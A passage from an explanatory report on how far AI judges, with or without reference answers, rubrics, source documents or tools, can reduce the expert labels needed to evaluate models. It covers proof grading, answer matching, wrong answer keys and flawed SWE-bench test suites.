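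On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own ability. On hard maths problems it levelled off at around 65%, and on hard problems in the other two domains it barely changed. When the researchers used judges to filter the answers of strong models, neither GPT-4o nor the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B helped much, so GPT-4o did little better.

### Training a judge to check

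Training may make AI judges more accurate. In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model to decide whether a solution to a competition maths problem is correct. Its accuracy on solutions to AIME 2024 rose from 62.5% to 94.5% during training, compared with 80.9% for OpenAI's o1-mini, which had no special training for this task. A majority vote over many of the trained model's verdicts raised its accuracy to about 97.5%.

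The trained judge follows the solution step by step and also works backwards, checking whether a conclusion fits the original conditions. Working backwards is the kind of check that makes maths easier to verify than to solve. Shi and Jin found that a problem that is hard to solve isn't necessarily hard to judge, and vice versa. For one problem that the evaluated model solved 67% of the time, the judge was wrong on 17 of 64 solutions.

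The researchers trained the judge only on problems that had both right and wrong sampled solutions, a choice worth copying. With the other problems included, a judge can learn to guess from the difficulty of the problem without finding the mistake in the solution, and its accuracy ended up lower.

On the held-out AIME 2025 problems, the judge's voted accuracy was about 96%. The model that wrote the solutions scores 54.2% on that competition, so if the judge's mistakes split evenly between false acceptances and false rejections, the label-saving factor is about 6.5. This is the largest saving that any study in this section implies for an unaided judge.

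The AIME 2025 result is limited evidence because the test has only 30 problems and a script can grade their whole-number answers, so there were no expert labels to save. The training also depended on a large supply of problems with known answers. Human reviewers did find that Heimdall caught most issues in maths proofs, which weren't part of its training, and this is more relevant to tasks that need experts. The study shows how much training can improve checking, but it doesn't test a weaker model judging a stronger one.

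### Olympiad proofs

Proofs are a good test because no script can compare them with a stored answer, and expert graders are expensive. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collects 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to 80 recent, mostly open-ended olympiad problems. Experts labelled all 1,860 steps, and a solution counted as correct only if every step was correct and sufficiently justified. Each solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and 63 more to review, over 500 hours in total.

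GPT-5 was the best of the 29 judges, with a balanced accuracy of 89.7% on whole solutions. The published rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were correct, so a judge that marked every solution wrong would agree with the experts on 79% of them. The agreement rates and label-saving factors in the table below are calculated from the published rates, assuming unlimited verdicts.

| Judge | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs rejected | Agreement rate | Label-saving factor |
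|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 93.7% | 92.0% | 2.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 90.5% | 88.5% | 1.84 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88.1% | 79.7% | 81.5% | 1.51 |
| o3 | 90.5% | 75.9% | 79.0% | 1.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.6% | 58.9% | 67.0% | 1.27 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.6% | 16.5% | 33.5% | 1.03 |

Only GPT-5 gets past the two-fold limit on label savings, and not by much. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats the majority baseline by more than nine points but saves less than half of the labels. OpenAI's o3 agrees with the experts exactly as often as a judge that rejects every proof, although its verdicts carry some information. The weakest judges accept nearly every proof, and their few rejections save almost no labels.

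GPT-5 wrote some of the proofs and had the highest share correct, so it isn't a weaker judge here. The factors also pool three quite different models. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only four fully correct solutions out of 72, so a judge that fails every solution would have 94.4% agreement on that model alone.

Pandit and colleagues measured how well three of the judges graded each model's proofs, though only for single steps. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors most easily. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, labelled most steps correct whichever model wrote them, and couldn't identify the stronger models' errors. This matches what Zhou and colleagues found on problems with short answers.

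The researchers also asked whether checking a solution is easier than writing one. Each of the three models judged its own solutions, and the researchers compared the share of steps it judged correctly with the share it had written correctly. The share judged correctly was higher for nearly all problems, which makes them optimistic that a verifier may not need to be as strong as the model it checks.

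I don't think this comparison supports much optimism. A judge that marks every step correct is right on the same share of steps as the model. If 70% of the steps in a solution are correct, a judge only needs more than 70% accuracy to out-score the model. If 30% are correct, a judge that flips a coin would usually out-score it. The fair comparison is with the majority baseline, which always gives the more common label. The judges were also grading their own work.

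Judges make the mistakes on proofs that we would expect from the sceptical argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a general result but proved it for only one input, and Claude Sonnet 4 split a problem into cases and left one out. The open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted both steps. A missing case is hard to catch because nothing on the page is wrong, so the judge has to work out which cases there should be.

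Results on easier problems are a poor guide to how well a judge will check harder ones. On a measure that penalizes lopsided judging, Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on the first-error task of ProcessBench, an older benchmark, but 2.5 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*. Longer reasoning helped. On the same measure, the step-level score of gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Majority voting over up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference, unlike voting over the specially trained judge's verdicts on AIME.

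### Recognizing a fact without being able to recall it

Knowledge questions may be easier to check than to answer. A person may fail to remember a name but recognize it in a list, and Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that language models behave similarly. They taught invented facts to eight open models, and each model could confirm a fact before it could produce it. When training moved on to other material, the ability to produce the facts collapsed, while the ability to confirm them declined more slowly.

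They then tested commercial models on real facts, including the scores of old basketball games. For games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled the score half of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. On an even mix of correct and incorrect scores, it would therefore be right 84% of the time, but guessing would be right half of the time. The study's corrected measure subtracts this majority baseline, which leaves 34 points, less than the 50% of scores that the model recalled.

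Rates like these don't allow large savings either. If the evaluated model also scored 50% and the judge's rates stayed the same, the agreement rate would be 84% and the label-saving factor 1.87. For a stronger model that recalls 90% of the scores, agreement would be 81%, well below the baseline, and the factor would be 1.27. These figures are calculated from the published rates and may be too high. The study's incorrect scores were corrupted versions of the real ones, and a strong model's mistakes may be more plausible. The study also didn't have weaker models judge stronger ones.

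According to Davidson and colleagues, models can neither recall nor recognize facts with little coverage online, can recognize but not recall facts with moderate coverage, and can do both with well-covered facts. A weaker judge helps only with the middle group, and an evaluator can't easily tell in advance which questions belong there.

Outdated facts are another weak point. After the researchers replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as correct. Commercial models made a milder version of this mistake with weekly music charts. They were more likely to accept a wrong song for a given position if it held that position the week before or after. Errors from stale knowledge are presumably common, and such a judge would miss many of them.

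The smaller, cheaper versions of a model, which evaluators might prefer as judges, kept more of their ability to accept correct statements than of their ability to reject incorrect ones. Higher reasoning settings didn't meaningfully improve overall accuracy.

### Judging one answer is easier than writing the key

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that although models can often recognize a right answer, it is much harder for them to write an answer key or test suite that can be used for every answer. In one experiment, models were given a short list of words and a rule such as "contains a double letter", and had to either judge each word separately or list all the words that fit. In the Qwen2.5 family, the score for judging (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.60 to 0.77 as the models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, while the score for listing rose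 from 0.26 to 0.48.

The difference was larger for code. Models that scored 0.74 to 0.90 at judging whether a program was correct wrote test suites that accepted 19–42% of correct programs, often because the tests checked for behavior that was not in the specification. By Dorner and colleagues' bound, a judge that accepts 42% of correct answers has a label-saving factor of at most 1.72, even if it rejects every wrong one.

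Most mistakes in the lists were omissions, which are hard to catch in review. Models that reviewed an answer key found a planted wrong entry six to seven times as often as a missing one. This is because, as with missing cases in proofs, a reviewer can only notice a missing entry by working out what the full list should contain.

These results come from models that answered in one attempt without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning almost closed the gap for GPT-5.1 on the word lists, where a simple rule defines the right answers. On test suites, it shrank the gap by about two thirds for Claude Opus but not at all for GPT-5.1. An evaluator who has the choice is therefore safer having the judge assess answers one at a time than having it write the standard for all of them.

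### Signs that a task is easier to check

An evaluator can often make a good guess before paying for a pilot sample of labels:

- **The question contains the test.** Sudoku, 3SAT and many equations state every condition a right answer must meet, so a judge can try the answer against them. If the test depends on a fact outside the question, as in most of MMLU, the judge has to know the fact.
- **One visible violation is enough to show that an answer is wrong.** This is true of a broken constraint in a puzzle. It's less true of a long proof or a security review, where the judge has to notice what is missing. False acceptances are then likely, especially if the evaluated model is strong.
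- **The model fails because it has to search.** A judge can skip a search, but it can't skip missing knowledge. If the evaluated model already checks its own work, expect it to have caught the easy mistakes.
- **A competent person checks much faster than they solve.** This is cheap to time on ten or so answers. In *Hard2Verify*, grading took 90 minutes on average, even with an official solution to refer to. That's as long as contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad get per problem, so olympiad proofs look close to symmetric for people.

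The last check is to read the judge's reasoning in 20 or 30 verdicts and count how often it solves the problem again and how often it tests the answer it was given. If it mostly solves the problem again, its own score on the task is a reasonable first guess at its agreement rate. The evaluator can easily try instructing it to substitute the answer back into the problem or look for a specific broken condition. If that doesn't change what the judge does, the evaluator should plan for at most a two-fold saving in labels, even on a task that is easy to check.

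## Giving the judge a reference answer, rubric or source

If the evaluator gives the judge privileged information such as the correct answer, the judge only has to check whether two answers match instead of solving the question again. A model that could never have produced the answer may still be able to do this.

The 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, an early study of LLM judging, tried giving the judge a reference solution. Some of those references turned out to be wrong, and *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) corrected them by hand. It also added 160 new maths and reasoning questions about business and finance, with references written by human experts. It found that whether a judge could answer a question itself strongly affected how well its verdicts on that question matched the human ones.

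*Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that, for most models, skill at answering correlates only weakly with skill at judging. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, since a model that answers well overall can be a mediocre judge and still grade worst on the questions it can't answer. A reference should help most on those questions.

What the judge has to do depends on what it receives:

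| The judge receives | Its job becomes | The skill it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A final answer | Matching | Recognizing the same answer in a different form |
| A full worked solution | Comparing | Following an argument that takes a different route |
| A rubric | Ticking criteria | Understanding each criterion and applying it strictly |
| The source documents | Looking up claims | Finding the right passage and reading it correctly |
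| A record of how the model got its answer | Looking for a faulty step | Knowing what a correct step looks like |

Matching needs the least skill. The record is the weakest help in principle, because it contains no standard of correctness.

### Matching a final answer

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 questions in maths, logic and general reasoning, each with a known answer, one right model response and one wrong one. At least two people labelled each response. Twelve models judged the responses with and without the known answer. Half the responses are right, so the majority baseline is 50%. The label-saving factors below are calculated from the agreement rates, assuming unlimited verdicts and equal numbers of false acceptances and false rejections.

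| Judge | Agreement without the answer | Agreement with the answer | Factor without | Factor with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 78.9% | 95.8% | 1.5 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 94.0% | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 92.0% | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.0% | 83.3% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.1% | 81.1% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.5% | 44.2% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A 4-billion-parameter judge that is given the reference answer is far more accurate than a 32-billion-parameter judge from the same family without it. A judge can be too small to benefit, though, since the smallest Llama model gained nothing from the answer.

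Many of these matches are easy. A simple script that compares answers agreed with the human labels on 86% of the numerical ones. To find hard matches, Yan and colleagues took responses on which five good judges had split three to two, and people labelled 1,000 of them. Of these, 709 were wrong, so a judge that rejected every response would score 70.9%. Qwen3-8B scored the same, and GPT-4o scored 72.6%. The best general-purpose model, gpt-oss-120b, reached 87.9%, which would cut the number of human labels needed by a factor of about 2.0 if it wrongly accepted as many responses as it wrongly rejected. Judges often rejected a correct list of values because it was in a different order, or a correct formula because the model hadn't simplified it.

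A recent experiment comes closer to what an evaluator would do. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a certain kind of device, with correct answers computed from a database of 45,441 device records. The open model Qwen3-14B answered every question under six setups, which gave 4,530 answers, only 20.4% of them correct. A judge that marked every answer wrong would therefore be right 79.6% of the time, which is the majority baseline.

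Three judges graded each answer first with the answer key and a tolerance rule, then with the text passages and database queries available to the model, and finally with only the question and answer. The label-saving factors are again calculated from the published error rates.

| Judge | What it received | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Agreement | Label-saving factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
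| Claude Opus 5.5 | Key | 0.1% | 2.3% | 99.4% | about 30 |
| | Passages and queries | 8.9% | 33.2% | 86.1% | 1.50 |
| | Neither | 11.1% | 30.7% | 84.9% | 1.45 |
| Qwen3-14B | Key | 10.3% | 16.6% | 88.4% | 1.85 |
| | Passages and queries | 30.1% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 1.06 |
| | Neither | 45.7% | 41.1% | 55.2% | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | Key | 17.0% | 7.3% | 85.0% | 1.74 |
| | Passages and queries | 25.6% | 44.5% | 70.5% | 1.07 |
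| | Neither | 58.0% | 22.4% | 49.2% | 1.03 |

Qwen3-8B is a smaller version of the model that wrote the answers, so it counts as a weaker judge here. Without the answer key, its verdicts are nearly useless. With the key, it beats the majority baseline by five points, so the premise of the two-fold limit fails, but it still saves less than half of the labels. It accepts only 17% of wrong answers, but because these outnumber correct ones four to one, about 42% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

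With the key, Qwen3-14B is a better judge than Claude Opus 5.5 without it, but only Opus came close to perfect when given the key. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) found a similar pattern when it gave two judges the correct answers and had them sort 330 responses into correct, incomplete and incorrect. By a strict count, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human grade on 68.7% of responses and Llama 3.1 8B on 54.2%. By a lenient count that also accepts "incomplete", both matched on about 84%. The small judge could tell whether an answer was roughly right but struggled to assign the exact grade.

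In the solar-cell study, the key is the ground truth, so it cannot be wrong. The VerifyBench labellers also worked from the known answers. These results show how well judges match answers to a key, and an evaluator will do worse if the key has mistakes.

### Comparing an answer with a full solution

Proofs have no final answer for the judge to compare with a reference. The judge can receive a correct proof and a marking scheme, but it still has to follow the model's argument, which may take a different approach.

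Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested how much a reference solution and marking scheme help a judge. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors meant to lose a certain number of points. This gave 48 solutions, which experts graded from 0 to 7. Fourteen models graded the same solutions with and without the reference solution and marking scheme. The researchers measured agreement using a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

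The reference and scheme raised the average kappa by only 0.06, a relative gain of about 24%. The best judge reached 0.53 without them, and no judge reached 0.70 even with them, while two experts agreed with each other at 0.76.

Some small models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, graded better without the extra material, because they couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up. On machine-made flawed proofs, Qwen3.5-9B gave 3.2 points too many on average with the reference, compared with 0.6 without it. After training on such examples, it gave only 0.3 points too many with the reference, and its kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.35. Without the reference, the same training barely changed its kappa. A small judge may therefore need training before a worked solution helps it.

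Better prompting also helps. Ospanov and colleagues had the judge argue for each of the eight possible grades, then focus on comparing the plausible ones. This raised the kappa of Gemini 3 Pro from 0.46 to 0.63, and that of Qwen3.5-27B from 0.41 to 0.57.

Other results on olympiad proofs look much stronger. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong et al., 2025) presents an automatic grader for IMO-ProofBench, a set of proof problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The grader was given reference solutions and grading guidelines. Its average grades for 14 models had a correlation of 0.96 with the experts' averages on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Across 170 internal models, the correlation was 0.87.

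These correlations compare averages over many answers, so they are weak evidence of label savings, which depend on how well *individual* verdicts correlate with the truth. If a judge gave every model one point too many, its averages would still correlate perfectly with the true ones. *Hyperagents* (2026) reports that the same grader marked 98 "almost correct" solutions as fully correct. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) adds that the grader can be less accurate on proofs written by AI, which are the ones an evaluator cares about. Luong and colleagues recommend using the grader alongside human graders when individual grades matter.

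Like unaided judges, judges with a reference solution make the mistake of passing almost-correct proofs. The reference shows the judge one complete argument, but the judge must still notice any gap in a different argument.

### Ticking criteria in a rubric

A rubric breaks a grade into smaller questions, such as whether an essay mentions a certain cause. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) found roughly that a detailed rubric lets any model grade, although the rubric's criteria were not what mattered.

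Lin had six inexpensive judges grade answers to twelve questions from Taiwanese national exams, using the full rubric, only the official answer, or neither. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers and not the judges, was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answer alone. With neither, it fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7 points out of 100. Judges still separated good answers from bad ones on a maths question they could solve themselves, but did much worse on questions that needed the answer key. With the full rubric, the frontier models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave almost the same scores as the cheap judges.

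No human graded these answers, so the experiment measures how consistent the judges are, not whether they are right. None of the judges could distinguish between the essays, even with a 26-level rubric.

Criteria seem to help more when there is no official answer. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 judged which of two responses was better, with and without a generated checklist. With the checklist, its kappa with human experts rose from 0.61 to 0.68 on summaries and from 0.49 to 0.79 on content generation.

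Other attempts to improve rubrics without human labels went less well. According to *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the wording of rubrics made judges agree more with each other but no more with people. *SoK* (2026), a review on grading legal answers, also reports that model-written elaborations of human rubrics lowered agreement. Evaluators who see judges agree more after a rewrite should check a sample of judgments against expert labels before concluding that the rubric improved.

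A good rubric that adds up points for what an answer contains can also miss a mistake that ruins the whole answer, unless the rubric's writer thought to include it. In a Polish study, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), three models took the qualifying exam for the board that hears public-procurement appeals, and each had to write a judgment. According to *SoK*, a judge with the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave the three judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee failed all three for fundamental errors and gave them 8 to 37 points.

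### Looking claims up in the source

If a model has to summarize an article or answer from documents, the judge can check its claims against those documents. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the model replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't say. A judge that saw only this careful answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. Once it saw the passages, it noticed that one gave a price per square foot.

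In the study's clearest experiment, three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17 decided whether documents supported 1,100 claims. Balanced agreement was between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it, so the cheapest judge with the document did much better than the most expensive judge without it. The document made the task easier, but the judges were still wrong on about a fifth of the claims. For an evaluated model that is right half the time, 79.5% agreement gives a label-saving factor of only about 1.5.

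The study also shows that a reference answer is sometimes a bad substitute for the source. On news summaries, judges given the article reached a balanced agreement of 76.9%, compared with 56.5% for judges given neither the article nor a reference. Judges given only a human-written reference summary reached 55.2%, and adding that summary to the article lowered agreement to 61.8%. With both, the judge wrongly flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31% with the article alone, because it treated accurate details as errors when the reference left them out.

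On questions with a single right answer, the pattern reversed. The judge reached 91.9% with the reference answer, 85.2% with the source text and 64.5% with neither. References are therefore safest when they contain the only acceptable answer. The researchers are from a company, Hosho. Most of the numerical predictions from their theory failed, but these two comparisons gave nearly the same results when they repeated them.

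Giving the judge the right passage matters more than giving it more text. When shown only the three sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the source, the judge still found 98% of the errors it found with the whole source, but it raised more false alarms. Giving it a document from another question raised false alarms by 69% compared with giving it no source.

Source passages barely helped Claude Opus 5.5 in the solar-cell study, as the table above shows. A judge can't check a median over hundreds of papers by reading eight passages. Before relying on passages, an evaluator should ask whether they contain enough to settle the question.

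The same study also gave the judge a record of how the model produced its answer. One of the six setups let the model query the database, and it got 52.6% of the questions right. Claude accepted 46.6% of this setup's wrong answers when it saw neither the answer key nor the queries, 26.0% when it saw the queries and their results, and 0.8% when it saw the key. The queries helped it catch errors such as computing a mean where the question asked for a median, but they raised the label-saving factor only from about 1.2 to 1.3. A record can expose a bad step, but a sensible-looking query may still answer the wrong question. Running a corrected query would be a better check, which requires tools.

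### Whether a reference saves expert work

Experts have to write the references, so using them may only shift expert work from grading answers to writing references. But experts write each question's reference only once, and the evaluator can reuse it for every model, whereas experts need to label each model's answers separately.

Suppose an evaluator has 500 questions and wants to score 20 models, each as precisely as 200 expert labels alone would allow. An expert needs one hour to work out a question and write down the answer, and 15 minutes to grade each response to it. The experts grade all 20 models on the same randomly chosen questions, so they work out each question only once. The judge can grade all 500 questions without references, but if it uses references, it grades only the questions that have one. The hours in the table come from the earlier formula for a limited number of judge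 verdicts.

| Plan | Questions the experts work out | Labels per model | Expert hours for 20 models | Hours for each further model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 200 | 200 | 1,200 | 50 |
| Judge without references, two-fold factor | 125 | 125 | 750 | 31 |
| Judge with 500 references, five-fold factor | 500 | 59 | 795 | 15 |
| Judge with 350 references, five-fold factor | 350 | 74 | 720 | 19 |
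| Judge with 300 references, thirty-fold factor | 300 | 19 | 395 | 5 |

Writing a reference for every question raises the total from 750 to 795 hours, even though the judge's label savings improve from two-fold to five-fold. With references for 350 questions, the total falls only to 720 hours. If the judge uses the references almost perfectly, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on the solar-cell questions, 300 references are enough and the total falls to 395 hours.

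Whether references are worth their cost depends on how many models the evaluator grades. The plan with 300 references is cheaper than the two-fold judge only for seven or more models, and the plan with 350 only for eighteen or more. An evaluator who keeps the benchmark for several years can spread the cost over many models, as long as the references stay secret and no model trains on them.

The two-fold factor is optimistic for a judge without references, since the unaided judges in the tables above reached only 1.0 to 1.5. At 1.5, the plan without references takes 924 hours, more than any of the plans with references. References also become worthwhile sooner when answers take long to grade. If grading took an hour per answer, the two-fold plan would need 2,625 hours and the plan with 350 references would need 1,830.

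Judges make the poorest use of references on proofs and long reports, which are often the answers that take longest to grade. Judges match short answers to references well, but an expert who has already worked out the question can grade those in seconds, and sometimes a script can too.

Experts don't always have to write references from scratch. Exam boards publish official answers, and Lin had a frontier model extract the scoring standards from exam papers once, so that cheap models could do the repeated grading. Han and colleagues computed their references from a database. In such cases the expert work of preparing references nearly disappears, and references are worth using even when grading only one model.

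### Wrong keys

If a share *w* of the keys is wrong, a judge that follows every key will reject correct answers to the questions whose keys are wrong. If key errors are unrelated to whether the model is right, and the model's wrong answers never match a wrong key, then all the judge's mistakes are false rejections, and the earlier formula for such a judge reduces to a label-saving factor of *b* + (1 − *b*)/*w*.

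For a model that scores 90%, the factor is 10.9 if 1% of keys are wrong, 2.9 if 5% are, and 1.9 if 10% are. The evaluator is thus much more sensitive to errors in the key when the model is strong. When 10% of keys are wrong, about half of the rejections are due to the model's errors and half to the key's.

Error rates of that size do occur, even in benchmarks written by specialists. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute, published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult maths problems, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some of these errors may have been in the questions rather than the answers. If 42% of a benchmark's reference answers were wrong, the factor would be at most 1.14 for a model that scores 90%.

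The debiased estimate corrects for wrong keys only if the experts who provide the ground-truth labels don't rely on the same keys. An expert who only compares the response with the key will repeat the key's mistakes, and the estimate will be biased with no sign of a problem. It helps if experts answer the labelled questions before they see the key. With 20 models, the evaluator can also look for questions where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key.

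A judge may also ignore a reference answer that conflicts with the answer it would give itself. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the reference. When the wrong reference was a random answer of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected responses that matched the new reference. With a plausible wrong answer, which is closer to a real error in a reference, it fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. GPT-5 lost less than three points in both cases. Qwen3-30B did much better with reasoning turned on, but ordinary prompting techniques helped little.

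This could be a bigger problem for weaker judges, which hold more false beliefs, but one variant of the experiment is more reassuring. In it, the judge graded answers to questions it had itself answered wrongly, once with the true key and once with its own wrong answer as the key. Its accuracy was nearly the same both times, so a true key seems to overcome a mistaken belief more easily than a false key overcomes a correct one. Judges resisted altered keys most when the replacement answer was a famous name. An evaluator can test a particular judge by planting a few altered keys and counting how often it follows them.

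### Incomplete references and lucky matches

Even a correct key can be incomplete, because its writer didn't think of every acceptable answer. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that used references wrongly accepted 5 of 624 open-ended answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the reference was incomplete. With these error counts, the label-saving factor would be about 2.5 for a model that scores 70%, but only 1.6 for one that scores 90%.

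Almost every accepted answer is correct, so the evaluator learns little from labelling more of them. Experts can instead spend most of their time on the rejected answers and add any valid ones to the reference list, which improves it for grading the next model. If they sample rejected answers more heavily, the estimate must weight accepted and rejected answers differently to correct for this. In the same study, giving judges retrieved facts raised the average score of 26 correct answers that the references had missed from around 0.3 to between 0.65 and 0.78.

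Some disagreements have no complete reference to settle them. *SoK* describes a study of the Thai bar exam in which the grading rules did not cover a point and three examiners interpreted it differently. Of 26 judges that graded against a reference, 22 scored in or near the majority reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, which was also defensible.

The opposite error, accepting an answer that matches the reference for the wrong reason, also occurs but is rarer. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) tested whether models could find information in long conversations. In one case, a model said it had found nothing relevant, then gave general advice that happened to contain the reference answer. A literal comparison counts this as correct, though the model had not found the information.

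### References written by a model

The evaluator can avoid the cost of expert references by having a model write them. *Do Before You Judge* proposes that the judge answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. This makes the judge's accuracy at answering a good guide to its accuracy at judging, which is useful. But that link is a drawback for an evaluator who wants to save more than half of the labels, because the two-fold limit then applies again.

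If the model that writes the references is wrong as often as the evaluated model, then *w* = 1 − *b*, and the formula for wrong keys gives a label-saving factor of 1 + *b*, which is always below two. The true factor is likely to be lower, because models often make the same mistakes, and a judge will accept a wrong answer that matches a wrong reference. A five-fold saving on a model that scores 90% needs references with an error rate of at most 2.4%, about a quarter of the model's own error rate.

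A stronger model could supply references that good, but there may be no model stronger than the newest frontier models. An expert can instead check a model's draft, which is faster than writing a reference when the answer is a single number or name. Checking saves less time when the reference is a list of acceptable answers or a rubric, because reviewers tend to miss omissions.

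## Giving the judge tools

A reference answer helps the judge only if somebody has already answered the question. A tool can produce evidence during grading. For example, the judge can run a program to see whether it crashes, or search for a page that supports a claim.

In some evaluations, a tool grades the model without an AI judge. For example, a hacking exercise may hide a secret string (a "flag") on a target machine, and a script passes the model if the model submits that string. Test suites and proof checkers work the same way. These checks cost almost nothing to run and leave few expert labels to save, so the two-fold limit hardly matters as long as the tool is right.

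In other evaluations, an AI judge uses tools only to gather evidence. It runs code, searches the web or looks at what an agent's actions changed, and then reaches its own verdict. The two-fold limit still applies to this judge, but the evidence may let it beat the majority baseline on tasks it couldn't do itself.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two situations where reading the answer isn't enough to judge it. Whether the answer is correct may depend on something the transcript doesn't record, such as whether a file now exists, or on a fact the judge doesn't know. Code execution and search were the most common tools among 34 tool-using judges covered in detail in the survey. The survey's definition of agent-as-a-judge excludes a vote among repeated runs of the same judge.

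### A code patch graded by tests

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of real issues from software projects on GitHub. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes it, the model receives a project's code and the text of an issue, and has to write a patch that resolves the problem. Suppose the issue is that a function crashes when it receives an empty list. The grading then goes as follows:

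1. A script applies the model's patch to a clean copy of the project.
2. It runs the tests that the developers wrote for the original fix, which fail on the old code.
3. It runs other tests that passed before, in case the patch broke something.
4. The patch passes only if every test passes.

Running tests grades a patch without anyone reading it. The result is reliable evidence that the code does what these tests require on these inputs, but the tests may not require what the issue asked for. If the function should return 0 for an empty list and no test checks the returned value, a patch that returns 1 passes, which is a false acceptance. If a test checks for the exact wording of an error message that the issue never mentioned, a correct patch with different wording fails, which is a false rejection.

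*Good Benchmarks* (2026) traces many false rejections to checkers that an author wrote by working backwards from one solution. Such a checker can reject other solutions that follow the instructions equally well. The tests in SWE-bench are especially prone to this, because the developers wrote them to check their own fixes and didn't expect anyone to use them to grade other people's patches.

### What audits of the tests found

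SWE-bench has gone through several rounds of repair. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Veritas* that 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks, flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions, and discarded 68.3% in all. SWE-bench Verified, published in August 2024, contains 500 of the remaining tasks. A year later, 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong patches.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported on an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit was bound to find mostly false rejections because it started from failures. To find false acceptances, an auditor has to look at patches that passed, as whoever found the 26 earlier cases must have done.

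OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that recommendation too in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. The estimate covers the public set, which has 731 tasks according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the broken tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading.

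The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes its author's independent audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some tests required a class to have the exact name the original developers chose.

Overly strict tests cause false rejections. Vague or misleading instructions mostly do too, because a model can build something reasonable that the tests don't expect, although two experts might also disagree about what counts as correct in these cases. If a narrow test requires a particular class name, a model that saw the original fix during training can pass by recalling the name, while a careful solver that never saw the fix can fail, which distorts rankings as well as scores.

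The effect of such flaws can be estimated by treating the test suite as a judge and applying the formula for one that makes only false rejections. Suppose a model truly solves 80% of the tasks and the 82 flawed suites in SWE-bench Verified reject every correct patch. The model's pass rate is then 67%, and the label-saving factor from correcting it with expert labels is about 2.0. If 30% of the suites reject every correct patch, the pass rate falls to 56% and the factor to 1.5. The tests would then agree with the experts on 76% of patches, compared with 80% for a judge that passes everything.

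These are worst cases, because a suite that rejects some correct patches may accept others. But they show that a test suite can be subject to the two-fold limit, even though evaluators normally treat its verdicts as correct.

Repairing the suite is usually a better use of expert time than correcting each model's score, because an expert audits each task once and the result can be used to grade every later model, as with a reference answer. If the evaluator drops the broken tasks instead of repairing them, the score describes a different and perhaps easier set.

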